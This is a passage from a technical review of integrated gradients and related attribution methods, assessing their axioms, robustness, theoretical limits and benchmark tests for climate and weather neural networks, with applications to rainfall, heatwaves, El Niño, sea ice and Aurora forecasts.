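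The limit is tightest when τ is infinite, but the heatmap is then uniform and explains nothing. If the temperature network's gradients are around 0.0001 per grid point, their squares are around 10⁻⁸, and with the recommended setting of τ = 3, all 10,512 shares are practically identical. Every grid point would get 0.00012 °C of the 1.3 °C of warming since 1850–1880. A useful τ would have to be close to 10⁻⁸.

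On six classifiers of photographs, the method improved three measures of stability by about 55 times on average over the next-best method. Two of these measures record the absolute shift in the attributions, which is bound to be small when thousands of positive attributions add up to one change in output. On the third, which corrects for the size of the attributions, the method still improved on the next-best method by between 1.4 and 13 times, and on ordinary integrated gradients by between 4 and 84 times. The attributions also overlapped about 28% better with the photographed objects. In tests that insert or delete the highest-ranked pixels, the method did about as well as the best existing one, but these tests use only the order of the pixels and so cannot detect whether the attributions are nearly uniform.

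Myana and colleagues do not discuss the axioms, but most of the answers follow from the formula:

| Axiom | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | The shares add up to 1 at every step |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | The formula uses only outputs and gradients |
| Symmetry | Yes | Interchangeable features with equal values have equal gradients along the line |
| Sensitivity axiom, part (a) | Not always | A gentle rise in output can cancel a smaller, steeper fall |
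| Sensitivity axiom, part (b) | No | A gradient of zero still earns a positive share |
| Linearity | No | The shares are not proportional to the gradients |
| Affine scale invariance | No | Changing a feature's units changes its gradient and so its share |

The failure of part (b) is severe when there are few features. For example, if F = x₁ and the network ignores a second input, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) with τ = 3 gives the ignored input 42% of the credit. On the other hand, a feature that equals its baseline value can now get credit, which ordinary integrated gradients never allows. Completeness is also no longer a useful check on the calculation, because the changes in output add up to the right total with any number of steps.

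### Explanations altered on purpose

Random noise is a milder test than a change designed to alter the heatmap. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that a barely visible change to an image can make its heatmap resemble any chosen picture while the class probabilities stay almost the same. For gradient-based methods, they traced this to curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes from one input to the next. They proved that the possible change in the heatmap is limited by the curvature multiplied by the distance between the original and altered inputs. The ripple in the example barely affects the output but has enormous curvature, which is why a shift of 0.003 rearranged the attributions.

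Myana and colleagues tested integrated gradients by searching for small changes to photographs that altered the heatmap as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Relative to the size of the attributions, these changes moved the integrated gradients heatmaps about two to four times as far as random noise did on five of the six networks. Heatmaps from their own method moved between 4 and 110 times less than those from integrated gradients. The search can miss changes that alter the heatmaps more, so these figures show that the heatmaps are vulnerable but don't set an upper limit on how far they can move.

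Measurement errors in a weather map aren't coordinated in this way, so the practical lesson is narrower. A stable forecast is not evidence of a stable heatmap, and anyone who relies on a heatmap to approve a network should know who prepared the inputs.

### The impossibility theorem

Even exact and perfectly stable attributions may not show how the network would respond if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that inferring this from attributions is, in general, no better than guessing.

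They consider methods that are complete and "linear", by which they mean something slightly different from the linearity axiom above. If a network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution must be what it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both qualify. The user picks one feature and wants to distinguish two behaviours near its present value, such as rising and falling. The theorem has two main assumptions:

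- The baseline lies outside the range of values the user is asking about. With an average over many baselines, it is enough that some of them do.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough. It must include functions that show either behaviour near the input and consist of just two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Any rule that uses attributions to judge whether a network's output rises or falls has two worst-case probabilities of being right, one over networks that rise and one over networks that fall. These add up to at most 1, so by this measure no rule beats tossing a coin, which gives 1/2 + 1/2.

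A single feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, so that by completeness the attribution is F(1) − F(0). All four of these networks output 1 at the input:

| Network | Between 0 and 0.8 | Above 0.8 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0 to 0.8 | Rises | 1 |
| B | Rises from 0 to 1.2 | Falls | 1 |
| C | Rises from 0 to 1 | Stays flat | 1 |
| D | Falls from 2 to 0.8 | Rises exactly as in A | −1 |

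A feature can have an attribution of 1 whether the network's output rises, falls or stays flat near the input. Networks A and D are identical near the input but have opposite attributions. The attribution depends on how the network behaves all the way back to the baseline, and a flexible network can behave in any way there. Adding features that the network ignores doesn't change this, because a complete and linear method still gives feature 1 the same attribution.

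This is unsurprising given the difference between response and contribution, but people do draw the inference. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem covers the worst case, which trained networks may avoid, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution, they report that at x = 1 the attribution and the slope have different signs at least a quarter of the time. The result as printed needs a further condition, such as baselines that average zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, which meets the printed condition, the signs differ only about 2% of the time, because a baseline so close to the input makes the attribution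 behave like the gradient.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used each attribution method to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values performed close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images.

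The test of raising or lowering seems unfair to integrated gradients, because its rule was to predict an increase whenever the attribution was above some threshold. In a linear model with the mean as the baseline, a feature below its mean gets an attribution with the opposite sign from its weight, so this rule fails even where attribution works perfectly. Dividing the attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would fix this. With each feature's minimum as the baseline, that difference is never negative, which may be why the minimum generally did better than the mean in these experiments. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every rule a user could apply, including the division.

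*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects instead that the theorem is unsurprising, because a linear summary obviously can't capture a network with many linear pieces. This understates the theorem, whose counterexamples need only a few pieces, as the table of four networks shows. The paper also gives its own proof that attribution fails on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing to groups instead. Grouping doesn't avoid the theorem, because Bilodeau and colleagues extend their proof to arbitrary groups of features.

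### Asking the network directly

Their own answer is to state the question precisely and then run the network. To find out whether the output responds to a feature within some range, try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the range has width δ, and the response to be detected has size ε, then n runs detect it with a probability of at least

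1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a response of 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially when several features may act together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a similar chance. For very small changes, the gradient answers the question in a single backward pass.

The temperature network's near-zero attributions from the 2025 baseline suggested that its output doesn't depend on El Niño. By the theorem, such attributions can't establish this for an arbitrary network, but it is plausible here because the network is small and nearly linear. A scientist could test it by pasting the 2025 temperatures for the El Niño region into the 2022 map and running the network again. The whole region has to change together, with a smooth transition at its edges, or the test would measure the response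 to a map that could not occur in a real ocean.

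## Tests against known answers and physical references

Researchers can check a heatmap directly only if they know in advance what it should show. Real weather data do not provide that answer, so some tests use artificial problems in which the researchers wrote the rule, and others use physical systems whose equations give the correct gradients. In both kinds of test, a mismatch can come from the network or from the attribution method, because the known answer describes the rule or the physics, while the heatmap describes a network that has learned it only approximately.

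### A known function of sea surface temperature

Mamalakis and colleagues invented a climate in which a regional variable depends on sea surface temperature through a formula of their choosing. They drew a million maps of monthly temperature anomalies at 458 grid points, with the same correlations between points as in observations. The output for each map is a sum with one term per grid point:

y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

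Each Cᵢ is piecewise linear with five break points. One break point is always at zero, so a warm anomaly need not have the opposite effect of a cold one, much as El Niño and La Niña have asymmetric effects outside the tropics. Neighbouring grid points have similar functions. Each function depends only on the anomaly at its own grid point and is zero when that anomaly is zero, so with a baseline of zero the correct attribution for grid point i is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

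They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. It explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in y on the other 100,000, whereas a linear regression explained 65%. They then computed the correlation between the heatmap and the correct attributions for each test map. The average was about 0.8 for integrated gradients, input times gradient, the basic rule of LRP, and occlusion, which sets one grid point to zero and records the change in output. It was about 0 for gradient maps and SmoothGrad.

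Gradient maps can score near zero even when the gradients are correct, because the score compares slopes with contributions. If the slope at a grid point is 2, the point contributes 2 when it is one degree warmer than average and −2 when it is one degree colder. Anomalies are negative about as often as positive, so slopes and contributions have almost no correlation on average.

The score of 0.8 for integrated gradients reflects the network more than the method. Applied to the exact function that produced the data, integrated gradients would score a perfect 1, because the gradient for grid point i is the slope of Cᵢ, and the average slope between 0 and xᵢ, multiplied by xᵢ, is Cᵢ(xᵢ). Apart from any error in the integration, the shortfall must come from the difference between that function and the one the network learned. Mamalakis and colleagues also warn that this difference put a perfect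 score out of reach.

Their linear regression is an even clearer example, because weight times anomaly is exactly the right attribution for a linear model with a baseline of zero. The average correlation with the correct answer was still only about 0.55, so the whole shortfall came from the model, not the attribution method.

A network can explain 99% of the variance and still produce heatmaps with a correlation of only 0.8, because the 99% refers to the sum. Krell and colleagues later found, with the same kind of data, that a network can divide credit between neighbouring points in many ways without losing accuracy.

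Input times gradient tied with integrated gradients, though it should have done worse. If the function at a grid point rises with a slope of 0.5 up to an anomaly of 1 and falls with a slope of −0.5 beyond it, the correct attribution at an anomaly of 1.5 is 0.25. Integrated gradients and occlusion both give this value on the exact function, but input times gradient gives 1.5 × −0.5 = −0.75, which has the wrong sign. The methods may have tied because the network smoothed over many of the bends at individual grid points, so that the gradient at the input was close to the average gradient.

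The test also couldn't have distinguished integrated gradients from occlusion or Shapley values, since all three give exact attributions for a sum of separate terms. The result is therefore good evidence against using gradient maps as attributions, but weak evidence for choosing integrated gradients over the other two methods.

One method, a popular LRP rule that passes credit only through positive contributions, was clearly faulty because it gave every grid point the sign of the prediction. In one example with a positive prediction, it marked the whole Atlantic as a positive influence, although the Atlantic had lowered the output.

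### Circles, squares and atmospheric rivers

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, used a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image and is well suited to recognising shapes. Each input image had 65 × 65 pixels and contained circles and squares of random size and position, with pixels set to 1 inside the shapes and 0 elsewhere. They trained the network on 450,000 images to classify whether the circles or the squares covered more area, and it classified slightly more than 99% of another 50,000 correctly.

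With a blank image as the baseline, every pixel in a square should count equally in favour of "squares", and every pixel in a circle should count equally against that answer. In one example, the squares covered 270 pixels and the circle 180. Integrated gradients mostly gave the squares positive attributions and the circle negative ones, but the values varied noisily from pixel to pixel. A composite version of LRP, which uses the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and the basic rule in the rest, scored best.

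| Method | Sea surface temperatures | Circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Input times gradient | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, basic rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Occlusion | about 0.8 | not tested |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, composite | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.58 on one map, ignoring signs | 0.1–0.2 |

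The correlations for sea surface temperature are averages over all the test maps, unless otherwise noted in the table. Those for circles and squares come from a few examples, but Mamalakis and colleagues report that the composite rule also had the highest correlations across many images.

They attribute the noise partly to gradient shattering. Another possible reason, which they don't test, is that the correct answer in this experiment comes from the task, which the network could solve without counting pixels. A network that detected the outline of each shape and inferred the area from it could classify every image correctly, but its output would depend mainly on the pixels along the outline, so an accurate heatmap of it would score badly. The network in the experiment also had three max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest values, so some of the speckle may accurately show how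 it responds to single pixels. A method that spreads credit smoothly over each shape will match the task's answer better, whether or not the network treats all the pixels alike.

Integrated gradients also depends on how the network responds to images on the line between the blank baseline and the input. Halfway along, the shapes are grey, but the network was trained only on pixels of 0 and 1, so its training did not determine how it should respond to a grey circle.

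In the same study, Mamalakis and colleagues tested zero inputs by subtracting 1 from every pixel, so that the shapes became 0 and the background −1. They adjusted the biases in the first layer to keep every prediction the same. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gave zero attribution to the inside of the shapes, just as it does to black pixels in a photograph. The study's summary table nevertheless lists integrated gradients among the methods that can handle zero inputs. That is right only if the user shifts the baseline with the data, in this case to −1.

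They then trained a deeper network on ClimateNet, a set of simulated days on which experts had marked every atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of moist air). The network took two wind components and the total water vapour in the air column as input, and classified each region as containing no atmospheric river, one, or at least two. The data set has only 456 days. They cut each map into six pieces, which gave 2,370 training examples and 366 test examples. The network classified 62% of the test examples correctly.

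For a region with two atmospheric rivers, the heatmaps from integrated gradients, input times gradient and the basic LRP rule were so noisy that Mamalakis and colleagues could draw no conclusion from them. Composite LRP and Deep SHAP highlighted the winds along the two rivers. Nobody knows the correct attributions here, so this doesn't show that those two methods are more accurate, and Mamalakis and colleagues warn against trusting a heatmap because it makes physical sense. The network misclassifies more than a third of its test examples, so it may well respond to small, meaningless details, in which case the noisy heatmaps could be the more accurate ones. The experiment does show that integrated gradients can produce heatmaps of no practical use for a deep convolutional network.

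### Scoring heatmaps when nobody knows the answer

For problems like ClimateNet, researchers often score heatmaps on properties that they think a good explanation should have. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) scores heatmaps this way for networks that predict the decade of an annual mean temperature map. The maps came from 40 simulations of 1920–2080 and had 13,680 grid points each. A fully connected network predicted the right decade for 67% of the test maps, and a small convolutional network for 71%.

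They measured five properties and converted each measurement into a skill score:

S = (q − q_random) / (q_perfect − q_random)

Here q is the method's result and q_random is the result for a heatmap of random numbers. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 1 is perfect. The fully connected network produced these scores, except that the last row covers both networks:

| Property | Test | Skill scores |
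|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Add slight noise to the map and measure how much the heatmap changes | 0.85–0.93 for every method |
| Faithfulness | Change grid points with large attributions and see whether the prediction changes | At most 0.6, reached by integrated gradients, input times gradient and basic LRP |
| Randomization | Disturb the network's weights and see whether the heatmap changes | 0.58–0.99, highest for gradient maps and their variants |
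| Complexity | Measure how far a few grid points dominate the heatmap | At most 0.47 |
| Localization | Count how many of the top grid points lie in the North Atlantic | At most 0.33 |

Bommer and colleagues measured each property in two ways, which didn't always agree. For randomization, they also tested whether the heatmap changed when they explained a decade that the network had not chosen. Scores on that test were only 0.1–0.58, which they attributed to gradual warming making neighbouring decades look alike.

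Integrated gradients did about as well as input times gradient and basic LRP. It scored better than gradient maps on faithfulness but worse on randomization. Bommer and colleagues recommend choosing the properties that matter for a project and then the method that scores best on them. For this network, they chose basic LRP.

High scores on these properties don't guarantee a correct explanation. A method that returned the same picture for every input would get a perfect score for robustness, because noise would never change the picture, and a score of zero for randomization. Robustness can also be undesirable. Higgs and colleagues point out that near a tipping point a small change in the state causes a large physical response, so a heatmap that changes sharply there may be accurate. Explanations that highlight only a few places score better on complexity, but a network may combine weak evidence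 from thousands of grid points. It may even need to do so to perform well on this task, because a single place is a noisy indicator of the decade.

The localization test assumes that a chosen region matters to the network. Bommer and colleagues chose the North Atlantic because an earlier study had found that its patch of cooling was important to such a network. They suggest that the low scores may reflect a poor choice of region. The measurement itself also seems partly responsible. It counts how many of the top 10% of grid points (1,368 points) lie in the region, but the region contains only about 590 points on this grid. By the published formula, even a heatmap with its largest values at every point in the North Atlantic would have a skill of only about 0.4.

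### What deletion tests measure

Faithfulness is the property closest to correctness, and researchers usually measure it by deletion. Bommer and colleagues used a version called ROAD, short for "remove and debias":

1. Rank the grid points by attribution.
2. Remove the top 1%, then the top 2%, and so on up to 50%, and fill the gaps with estimates.
3. At each stage, record for how many maps the network still names the same decade.
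4. Plot this share against the percentage removed and take the area under the curve. A small area means that the prediction changed early, which counts as faithful.

An insertion test instead adds the top-ranked features to an empty image. Either test can compare attribution methods, but Mamalakis and colleagues note that the best-scoring method may still be far from correct, since nobody knows how quickly the prediction would change if the features were ranked perfectly.

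How a test fills the gaps also matters. ROAD estimates a missing value from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which avoids the strange images that earlier tests produced by painting pixels black. But on a smooth temperature map, the neighbours contain almost all the information that the test is meant to remove. Suppose a network's output is x₁, and a neighbouring point x₂ always has the same temperature. The correct attribution gives everything to x₁. If a test deletes x₁ and fills the gap from x₂, the output doesn't change, and the correct heatmap looks unfaithful. Removing larger areas weakens this effect, because the points in the middle have no remaining neighbours from which to estimate their values.

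The second faithfulness measurement masks 40 random grid points at a time and compares the change in output with the sum of their attributions. Krell and colleagues used much the same check. Bommer and colleagues computed integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, which is the average map in their standardised data, but masked the points with random values between 0 and 1, so the attributions and the test used different baselines. For a linear model with standardised inputs and weights that average zero, this mismatch alone would lower the score of exact attributions from 1 to about 0.87. Masking with zeros would remove the mismatch.

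Gradient maps scored below zero on this metric, which is unsurprising because they don't measure contributions. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours attribution methods by design.

Higgs and colleagues object more generally that changing a few grid points usually breaks the physical balance between wind, pressure and temperature, which depend on one another. They suggest changing whole physical features instead, such as a connected region or a set of coupled fields. That would make the test more relevant to meteorology, but someone would have to decide what counts as a feature.

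The scores for composite LRP show how much the choice of test can matter. It came closest to the correct answer for circles and squares, but on the convolutional decade network Bommer and colleagues found it less faithful than basic LRP, input times gradient and integrated gradients, though more robust. The two studies used somewhat different composite rules, which may explain part of the conflict. The first study also compared the heatmaps with the rule of the task, while Bommer and colleagues compared them with the network's reaction to missing data. A method that produces tidy shapes regardless of what the network does would do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

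### Physical references from the Lorenz equations

The sea surface temperature test had a known answer but no interactions. Higgs and colleagues found a problem that has both. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simplified model of convection with three variables:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The products xz and xy make the variables interact. The system is chaotic, and its states trace a shape like a pair of butterfly wings. A state circles one wing, or lobe, for a while and then crosses to the other. Small differences grow slowly on the lobes but quickly in the region between them, where a slight change determines which lobe comes next.

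Higgs and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data. Because they knew the equations, they could also compute the true gradient of each forecast variable with respect to each starting variable. Meteorologists call the model that supplies these gradients the tangent-linear model. The researchers then put the true gradients into the formulas of the attribution methods:

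| Family | Methods | Physical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient maps | True gradient |
| Implicit baseline | Input times gradient, LRP | True gradient times the variable's value |
| Explicit baseline | Integrated gradients, Shapley values | Average true gradient on the line from the baseline, times the variable's distance from the baseline |

The last reference is integrated gradients applied to the Lorenz equations instead of to the network, with the average state as the baseline.

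They compared every method with every reference at 500 states. When a method and a reference belonged to the same family, the sizes of their values correlated at 0.86 to 0.99, excluding the LRP rule that ignores negative contributions. Across families, the correlation was 0.19 to 0.33. The gap was smaller for agreement on sign, which was 0.90 to 1.00 within a family and 0.65 to 0.76 across families.

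The corridor between the lobes shows why the families disagree. Gradient maps have their largest values there because a small change in x or y can send the forecast to the other lobe. Integrated gradients gives the variables little importance near the middle of the corridor because x and y are close to their averages of roughly zero. Both results are correct, because gradients measure how the forecast responds to a small change in a variable, while integrated gradients measures how much the variable contributes to the forecast.

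These scores can't show which family is best, because each method is scored against a reference built from its own formula. A high score means that the network's gradients resemble those of the Lorenz equations. The result is still useful for integrated gradients because it is relevant to the problem of unrealistic inputs. A line from the outer edge of a lobe to the average state crosses the hole in the middle of the lobe, which the system almost never enters. The network had almost no training there, yet the attributions matched the physical reference well. With three variables, the network only has to fill a small gap between familiar states. The result may not hold for weather maps, which can be unrealistic in many more ways.

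### Why the best forecasts had the worst explanations

Higgs and colleagues also examined how the methods' agreement with their references varied across the butterfly. At each state, they measured how unevenly the true dynamics stretch small differences by dividing the largest stretching by the smallest. This ratio is high in the corridor and lower on the lobes. For six of the seven methods, the explanation error fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The forecast error rose with the ratio, with a rank correlation of 0.23. Explanations from those six methods therefore tended to be least accurate on the lobes, where the forecasts tended to be most accurate.

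The proposed reason is that wrong gradients cause larger forecast errors in the corridor than on a lobe. If a network has the wrong gradients in the corridor, small differences between states lead to large forecast errors, and training corrects the gradients. On a lobe, all forecasts from similar states end up in nearly the same place, so a network can predict well even with the wrong gradients, and training does little to correct them.

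This account is plausible, but the error measure probably contributes to the pattern. Higgs and colleagues used one minus the cosine of the angle between the network's gradient and the true one, which compares their directions but not their sizes. If the true gradient is (5, 0) and the network's is (5, 0.5), the error is 0.005. If the true gradient is (0.5, 0) and the network's is (0.5, 0.5), the mistake is the same size, but the error is 0.29. Small mistakes therefore add little to the error where one strong response dominates. The correlation of 0.23 is also weak, and the study doesn't report a direct correlation between forecast error and explanation error. The safer conclusion is that a low forecast error on the lobes provides little evidence that the gradients there are right.

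In an appendix, Higgs and colleagues repeated the integrated-gradients calculation, replacing the average-state baseline with an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe. The two lobes had looked roughly alike with the average state. With the new baseline, importance was close to zero near that edge and grew towards the corridor and the right lobe, because the variables there differ most from their baseline values.

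They also computed Shapley values, using a set of nearby states as the baseline for each input. The result resembled a gradient map, with the largest values in the corridor, as expected with baselines so close to the input.

### Gradients of weather models

Full weather models have no exact reference, but some physics-based models have an adjoint, a program that computes how a forecast quantity responds to small changes in the starting state. TheGradient it produces is the physical counterpart of a network's gradient map. *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for cyclone Xynthia at a lead time of 36 hours and found very similar structures. Both traced the storm's strengthening to the same narrow filament of moisture, though the network's pattern was smoother. A 2026 follow-up to *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning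 Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024), by the same group, was less encouraging. According to Higgs and colleagues, it compared the gradients of two learned models, GraphCast and NeuralGCM, with those of a conventional one. GraphCast showed a spurious response at the location of the perturbation, lacked the expected pattern upstream and overestimated the effect of moisture about tenfold. NeuralGCM, which combines learned parts with a physical core, had noise between vertical levels.

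Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* that a learned model and a physical one usually differ in resolution, variables and the processes they represent, so their gradients might differ even if each model were right about its own version of the atmosphere. To avoid this problem, the researchers trained four networks on simulations of a fluid heated from below and compared the networks' gradients with the adjoint of the same simulation. The target was the mean temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead.

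All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. Their gradients varied much more in accuracy. Cosine similarity with the adjoint is 1 when the patterns match perfectly. It averaged about 0.8 for the best forecaster but only about 0.3 for the second-best, which did no better than the worst forecaster. For three of the networks, the typical error in the gradient map was larger than the typical magnitude of the true map, so a map of zeros would have had a smaller error.

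Chen and colleagues then perturbed the starting states and ran the networks forward. The gradients correctly predicted how each network would respond, but the simulation responded differently. The gradient maps therefore accurately described networks that had learned the wrong dependencies. This is stronger evidence than the Lorenz result that a network can forecast well even when its gradients don't match those of the system it models, because the fluid has far more variables and the comparison covers several kinds of network.

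None of these studies of weather models or heated fluids tested integrated gradients. A physical reference for the method would need an adjoint run at every point on the line from the baseline to the input, as Higgs and colleagues did for three variables. The physical model would also have to start from blends of the baseline and the input, in which wind, pressure and moisture may be out of balance. If they are, part of the model's response would be the atmosphere adjusting to an impossible starting state.

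## What the method has shown about climate and weather networks

Few of the networks that meteorologists want to explain have a known answer or an adjoint, so researchers who apply integrated gradients to them judge the heatmaps by textbook meteorology, a second attribution method, or experiments on the network's inputs. Integrated gradients is less common in this field than Shapley values. In their review of regression in Earth science, Higgs and colleagues describe five applications of methods that need a baseline. They list four under Shapley values alone, and the fifth, the study of global mean temperature, used both Shapley values and integrated gradients.

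### Rain, heat and the signal of warming

Integrated gradients was applied early on to MetNet-2, Google's network for forecasting rain up to 12 hours ahead. In *Deep learning for twelve hour precipitation forecasts*, Espeholt, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) compared the importance of the network's inputs at different lead times (how far ahead the forecast is). Vorticity, a measure of how strongly the air rotates, mattered little at short range and more towards 12 hours. A meteorologist would expect this, because rain already on the radar is the best guide to the next hour, while later rain depends on where air will rise, which forecasters have long used vorticity to work out.

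Lopez-Gomez, McGovern and colleagues (2022) studied heatwaves in *Global extreme heat forecasting using neural weather models*. Their convolutional network takes a week of daily averages of temperature, soil moisture, the heights of pressure surfaces and other fields, and predicts temperature anomalies across the globe for each of the next 28 days. They explained the predictions of a version trained with extra weight on extremes.

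They built the baseline so that the forecast from it would be close to the long-term average. First they made two artificial inputs, one with every feature at its minimum and one with every feature at its maximum. Then they searched the line between the two for the point where the predicted anomalies were closest to zero. They computed the attributions from that point, took absolute values, and averaged them over land and over the summers of 2015–2019. The main results were:

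- The current temperature anomaly was the most important input at every lead time.
- For extreme heat, the height of the 700 hPa pressure surface, the topography and the outgoing infrared radiation were important at all lead times.
- Soil moisture more than 7 cm deep gained importance as the lead time grew. Moisture in the top 7 cm was irrelevant throughout.
- Data from earlier in the week also mattered more at longer lead times.
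- For forecasts in general, the temperature anomaly dominated and soil moisture played a much smaller part.

Lopez-Gomez and colleagues support these results with earlier research instead of a test on the network. The results fit the physics well, since deep soil stays dry for weeks, and dry soil heats the air because little of the sun's energy goes into evaporation. But part of the contrast between extreme heat and ordinary weather could come from the baseline. If the soil is especially far from its baseline value on the hottest days, soil moisture will get more credit then than on other days, even if the network responds to it in the same way.

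Topography ranks high because the baseline apparently gives all land the same intermediate height. With a baseline of local averages, topography would get no attribution, because the height of the land never changes and would equal its baseline value. The result shows that the forecasts depend on where the mountains are, but it doesn't help explain why one summer day is hotter than another.

Gamido and Paraan (2024), in *Localizing regional signals of climate variability using integrated gradients*, studied which regions a convolutional network relies on for evidence of climate change when it assigns temperature maps to decades. They compared several attribution methods, chose integrated gradients because it performed best, and combined the heatmaps for each period. The regions that stood out resembled those found in earlier work with a different method. Bommer and colleagues had preferred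 basic LRP for a fully connected network on a similar task, so the best method may depend on the network.

Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropogenic fingerprints in daily precipitation revealed by deep learning*, trained a network to estimate the year's global mean temperature from one day's map of rainfall. They relied mainly on occlusion to find where daily rainfall reveals warming. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agreed with it that the main regions were the tropical eastern Pacific and the mid-latitude storm tracks. This agreement is fairly strong evidence about the network, because occlusion doesn't use gradients. When they ran the network on observed rainfall, its estimates left the range of natural variability in the mid-2010s.

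González-Abad, Baño-Medina and Gutiérrez (2023) used attribution to compare several networks that derive local temperatures over North America from coarse atmospheric fields, a task called downscaling. In *Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning Beyond Standard Validation Approaches*, they recommend examining attributions as well as error scores, especially for large regions and future climates.

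### El Niño, storms, sea ice and soil water

By 2025, papers about new networks routinely included integrated gradients, often in a supplement. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) studies ensembles of networks that predict the state of El Niño as one of several classes. The researchers explained the score of the predicted class and used climatology as the baseline, which is zero because the inputs are anomalies. They computed heatmaps for five networks at lead times of 1, 6 and 12 months and averaged the absolute values. In both periods they tested, the networks relied mainly on the tropical Pacific, which the researchers call unsurprising.

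The result may partly reflect the size of the inputs, because large anomalies tend to get large attributions and El Niño produces some of the largest ocean anomalies in the tropical Pacific. A map of the average absolute anomaly would show how much of the pattern comes from the inputs alone.

*Improving Medium Range Severe Weather Prediction through Transformer Post-processing* (2025) explains a network that turns global forecasts into probabilities of severe weather. The baseline was again zero, which represented the average forecast. The researchers explained four versions of the network, each taking different forecasts as input, for days 3 to 6. They included a case only if all four versions gave a probability above a threshold, which fell from 0.3 on day 3 to 0.15 on day 6. The attributions therefore describe confident forecasts of severe weather. They don't cover storms that the network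 missed or days when only some versions exceeded the threshold. Those days might reveal the most about how the versions differ.

For *RainPro-8* (2025), a network that estimates rainfall probabilities up to eight hours ahead, the developers used a different baseline. They set every feature to its minimum because the network then predicts almost no rain. They combined the attributions over space, time and samples into one importance score per feature, and plotted the scores against lead time. The minimum is a natural choice for radar, where it means no rain, but for other inputs it can represent severe weather, even if the network predicts almost no rain from the baseline as a whole. The minimum of an infrared satellite image would be the coldest cloud tops, which usually belong to thunderstorms, and the minimum of a west–east wind would be a gale from the east.

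*IceBench* (2025), a benchmark for networks that classify sea ice into six types, used integrated gradients and three other attribution methods. For a network that classifies patches of the map, longitude was one of the most important features for most ice types, and the month was very important for some. The month is a sensible feature to use because ice forms and melts with the seasons. Longitude is more worrying because it has no direct effect on ice. The network may have learned which type of ice was usual in each place during the training years, which could lead to errors as the Arctic warms. Agreement among attribution methods can't show whether this has happened, because they would all correctly identify longitude as important either way. Retraining the network without longitude and testing it on a region it hasn't seen would be more informative.

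The hydrology study *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for scaling* (2025) was an attempt to learn about nature. According to a summary by Higgs and colleagues, the researchers trained a recurrent network on simulations from a physics-based model to predict how water moves through the soil at each grid point. They then computed the importance of inputs such as rainfall and soil moisture at every time step, using expected gradients, the version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They used samples of the data as baselines.

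When they combined the results across the watershed, the importance of some features changed abruptly, and they linked these jumps to organised runoff, when separate wet areas connect and drain together. The simulated variables alone didn't show this pattern: soil moisture and horizontal flow had no abrupt rise, and vertical flow rose several times but dropped quickly, unlike the flow in the stream. The attributions seem to have revealed something that was hard to see in the simulation's output. But the original model computes the movement of water explicitly, so the proposed connections could be tested by tracing the water there, without using attributions.

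### Humid air over Zurich

Koprolin and colleagues released GeoXplain, their tool for explaining the weather model Aurora, in July 2026. Their worked example starts from the weather at 12:00 UTC on 15 July 2024. The target is the average humidity at about 1,500 metres in a box around Zurich, and the baseline is a blurred copy of the input. The tool varies only the fields the user selects, such as temperature and humidity, and holds the rest at their actual values. It shows a separate signed map for each field and height and does not sum the maps.

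In the first forecast, warm air southeast of Zurich had a positive attribution, and temperature near Lyon had a negative one. Koprolin and colleagues checked this with RISE, which covers random parts of a field and measures how the forecast responds. RISE highlighted similar regions, which they take as evidence that the pattern isn't just an artefact of the path from the baseline to the input. That seems right, but their version of RISE fills the covered parts with the same blurred field, so the agreement doesn't show that the pattern would hold with a different baseline.

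RISE also needs many masks to give stable results. In separate tests, the average correlation between two independent runs was 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024.

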